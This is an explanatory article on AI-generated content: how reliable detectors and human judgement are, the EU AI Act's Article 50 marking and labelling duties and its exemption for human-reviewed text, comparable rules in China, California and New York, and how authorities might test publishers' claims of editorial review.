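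A wrongly accused freelancer may lose the commission and future work, and has little way to prove that they did not use a chatbot. False accusations may also fall more heavily on people writing in a second language. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Detectors have improved since then, but a low false-alarm rate on opinion pieces from national newspapers does not guarantee a low rate for second-language writers. A flag is a reason to ask for notes and earlier drafts, but is not enough on its own to justify rejecting the work. Neither a flag nor a provenance mark shows whether the claims are true.

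### Can people tell without a tool?

People generally cannot tell AI-generated content from human work, according to the largest recent review. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) collected 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that tested this with text, images or voices. Seventeen studies, with 2,285 participants, found no convincing evidence that people did better than chance. Six, with 916 participants, found that they did, and the other seven drew no clear conclusion. Voices were the easiest to recognise and text the hardest. Experience often did not help. In one study, 20 oral and facial surgeons correctly identified the authorship of research manuscripts only 54 per cent of the time.

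The review probably understates how well some people can recognise AI-generated content. When testing whether each result was better than chance, Ramos used the number of people as the sample size, even when each person had judged many items. In one study, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy course recognised AI-written personal statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy. Because there were only two of them, this method does not count their result as statistically better than guessing. Ramos also screened only 1,200 of the 22,541 records the search found, stopping when the last hundred had yielded nothing eligible.

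A warning can make people much better at recognising AI. In a study of 21 women who chatted by text, those who knew their partner might be a chatbot were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who had not been told. The study was small, and a conversation offers clues that a finished article does not, but the result suggests that readers who have no reason to suspect AI will rarely notice it. This is one of the arguments for requiring labels by law.

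### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to mark what their systems produce. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems professionally, must tell the public about certain kinds of content.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms. The date had been in some doubt because the EU was amending the Act that summer. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The only delay it allowed under Article 50 was for providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August. They had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That period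 has ended, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make a means of detection available. The most detailed official explanation is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. In July the European Commission (2026) approved their content but left formal adoption until all the translations were ready.

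Several exceptions matter for technical publishing. Under the guidelines, providers need not mark source code, including comments written in ordinary language, or very short items such as image captions and labels. They also need not mark grammar corrections or translations, but they must mark summaries, as well as paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning. A provider would therefore have to mark a manual's AI-written explanations but not the code samples beside them.

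The duty also applies only to the provider. Websites and social media platforms that only pass on other people's content are not deployers, and the European Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve the marks but does not require it. This is a serious gap, because few test posts arrived with a label in 2025.

### Which publications need a visible label

The deployer must inform people directly, so a mark that only software can read is not enough. This duty covers deep fakes and text that an organisation publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. A deep fake is an AI-made image, recording or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would wrongly seem authentic or truthful.

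The European Commission reads "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety, and any economic, scientific or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate. Its examples include a newspaper website's AI summary of an article about a town council, a lifestyle article comparing diets for a disease, and a listed company's reports to investors. The duty does not cover novels, most product descriptions, or a consultant's written advice to a client.

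The label has to be noticeable from the start, so a line in the terms of use is not enough. Signatories of the code put it near the headline or elsewhere at the beginning of the text. They can use free EU icons, one for generated and one for modified content. In user tests, people noticed and understood the icons better when the icons included a word such as "modified".

Microsoft's garbled diagram would probably not have needed a label even if these rules had applied in February. A flowchart is hard to class as a deep fake. The other labelling duty covers only text on matters of public debate, and the diagram was an image in a lesson on merging branches. The generator's provider would have had to mark the image, but learners would not have seen the mark.

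A publisher counts as the deployer if a freelancer operates the AI on its behalf and under its control. But in an example from the guidelines, a company that orders an advertisement from an agency, without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, a newspaper that buys a finished supplement from a supplier that secretly used AI may have no duty to label it.

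A deployer or provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Anyone who believes that a publisher has broken the rules can complain to the national authority.

### The exemption for reviewed text

Text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it and it has undergone human review or editorial control. The exemption does not cover deep fakes.

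For the first condition, the European Commission's guidelines require either that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of the text, at least checking the facts, or that a responsible editor have real power to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance. The guidelines expressly rule out spelling and grammar checks, automated review, quick approval without engaging with the content, and "the mere existence of an editorial policy". Microsoft's validation process, which the company says covers formatting and appropriate language, would not qualify, though the author's review might.

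If AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off, the exemption lapses. This is a sensible response to late changes like those in Deloitte's Australian report. The second condition is that someone accepts ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, and that the public can easily find out who that is and how to contact them.

### China, California and New York

China offers no comparable exemption. Its labelling measures, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, have applied since 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that might mislead the public, and hidden labels in the files' metadata that identify the provider. A user can ask a provider for output without a visible label, but the user then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the provider must keep a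 record for at least six months.

Chinese law differs most from EU law in what it requires of platforms. A platform must check uploads for the hidden label and, if it finds one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds no label but the user declares AI use, it must label the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it must label the upload as suspected AI-generated content. These rules close part of the gap in EU law, but they bring back the false alarms of detectors, which now put a public label on the writer's work. The visible label also doesn't show whether, or how carefully, anyone checked the text.

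The United States has no general federal labelling rule for AI content, and state laws differ. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of large AI systems to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. The Act does not cover text. A 2025 amendment set its start date at 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, and requires large platforms to display provenance data from 2027.

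New York legislators introduced the NY FAIR News Act in early 2026. In its original form, the bill would require news organisations to label anything substantially created by generative AI and have an employee with editorial control review it before publication. European newspapers can choose between labelling an AI-generated article and reviewing it, but the New York bill would require both, so news organisations could not publish unreviewed AI articles simply by labelling them. However, a newsroom that had checked every fact would still have to label the article and accept any trust it lost as a result.

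### Does the EU exemption reward real review?

In principle, the EU exemption gives publishers a reason to review AI-generated text properly, because they can then leave off a label that tends to lower readers' trust. The exemption could also make labels more informative. Readers in one of the experiments described earlier seemed to take an "AI-generated" label to mean that no human had been involved. That would be roughly true of labelled news if publishers followed the EU rules and labelled only what they had to.

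It is difficult to prove that a text was reviewed. Under the European Commission's code, media companies already subject to editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a written policy that names whoever holds editorial responsibility and outlines the measures and staff for review, but they do not have to document the review of any individual text. National authorities intend to concentrate on whether signatories follow the code. A signatory can therefore show an inspector a policy and a list of staff, although under the guidelines a policy is not enough to earn the exemption.

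The drafters had a respectable reason to require so little. They wanted to protect editorial independence, and a government authority that could demand the checking notes for any news article might learn who a newspaper's sources were. But as a result, there is no label for readers or record for the authority to see, and often only the publisher knows whether anyone checked a source.

The fines may do little to deter a small publisher from falsely claiming to review its articles. Suppose a publisher has a turnover of €2 million and publishes 2,000 AI-drafted articles a year. If checking each article costs €50, the annual bill is €100,000. The highest possible fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or €60,000. If the publisher considered only a single fine, it would save money by making the false claim, even if it was certain to be caught. It could also comply without checking anything by labelling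 every article, so its main reason for making the claim would be the expectation that labels would drive readers away. Repeated fines and public embarrassment would make the claim less attractive, and a larger company has more to lose.

A false claim of editorial control need not be deliberate, since an overloaded editor who approves 60 articles a day may sincerely believe that this counts. Naito points out that disclosure does not remove the need for review if nobody can verify the disclosures at scale. The same applies to claims that a review took place.

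The code does give authorities one useful means of testing such claims, because the policy must describe the people assigned to review. Suppose a website publishes 600 AI-generated articles a week and lists two full-time reviewers, who together work 80 hours. They have

80 × 60 ÷ 600 = 8 minutes per article

Fact-checking an article with 20 factual claims would take 100 minutes at five minutes per claim. An inspector could therefore conclude, without seeing any notes or sources, that most of the articles cannot have had the fact-check that the guidelines require. The test catches only implausible claims of review, so a publisher that lists enough staff would pass even if those staff spent their time editing prose instead of checking facts.

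Published errors are evidence too, but they are harder to interpret, because the guidelines require an examination of the facts, not a perfect result, and even conscientious reviewers miss things. One wrong date should not disqualify a publisher from the exemption, but ten invented references in one article would be hard to reconcile with any fact-check. For cases in between, an authority would need to know what the reviewer checked and against what. Under the code, signatories may record the nature of each review. A publisher that does check its articles would lose little by keeping such a record, and could then show an inspector more than a policy.
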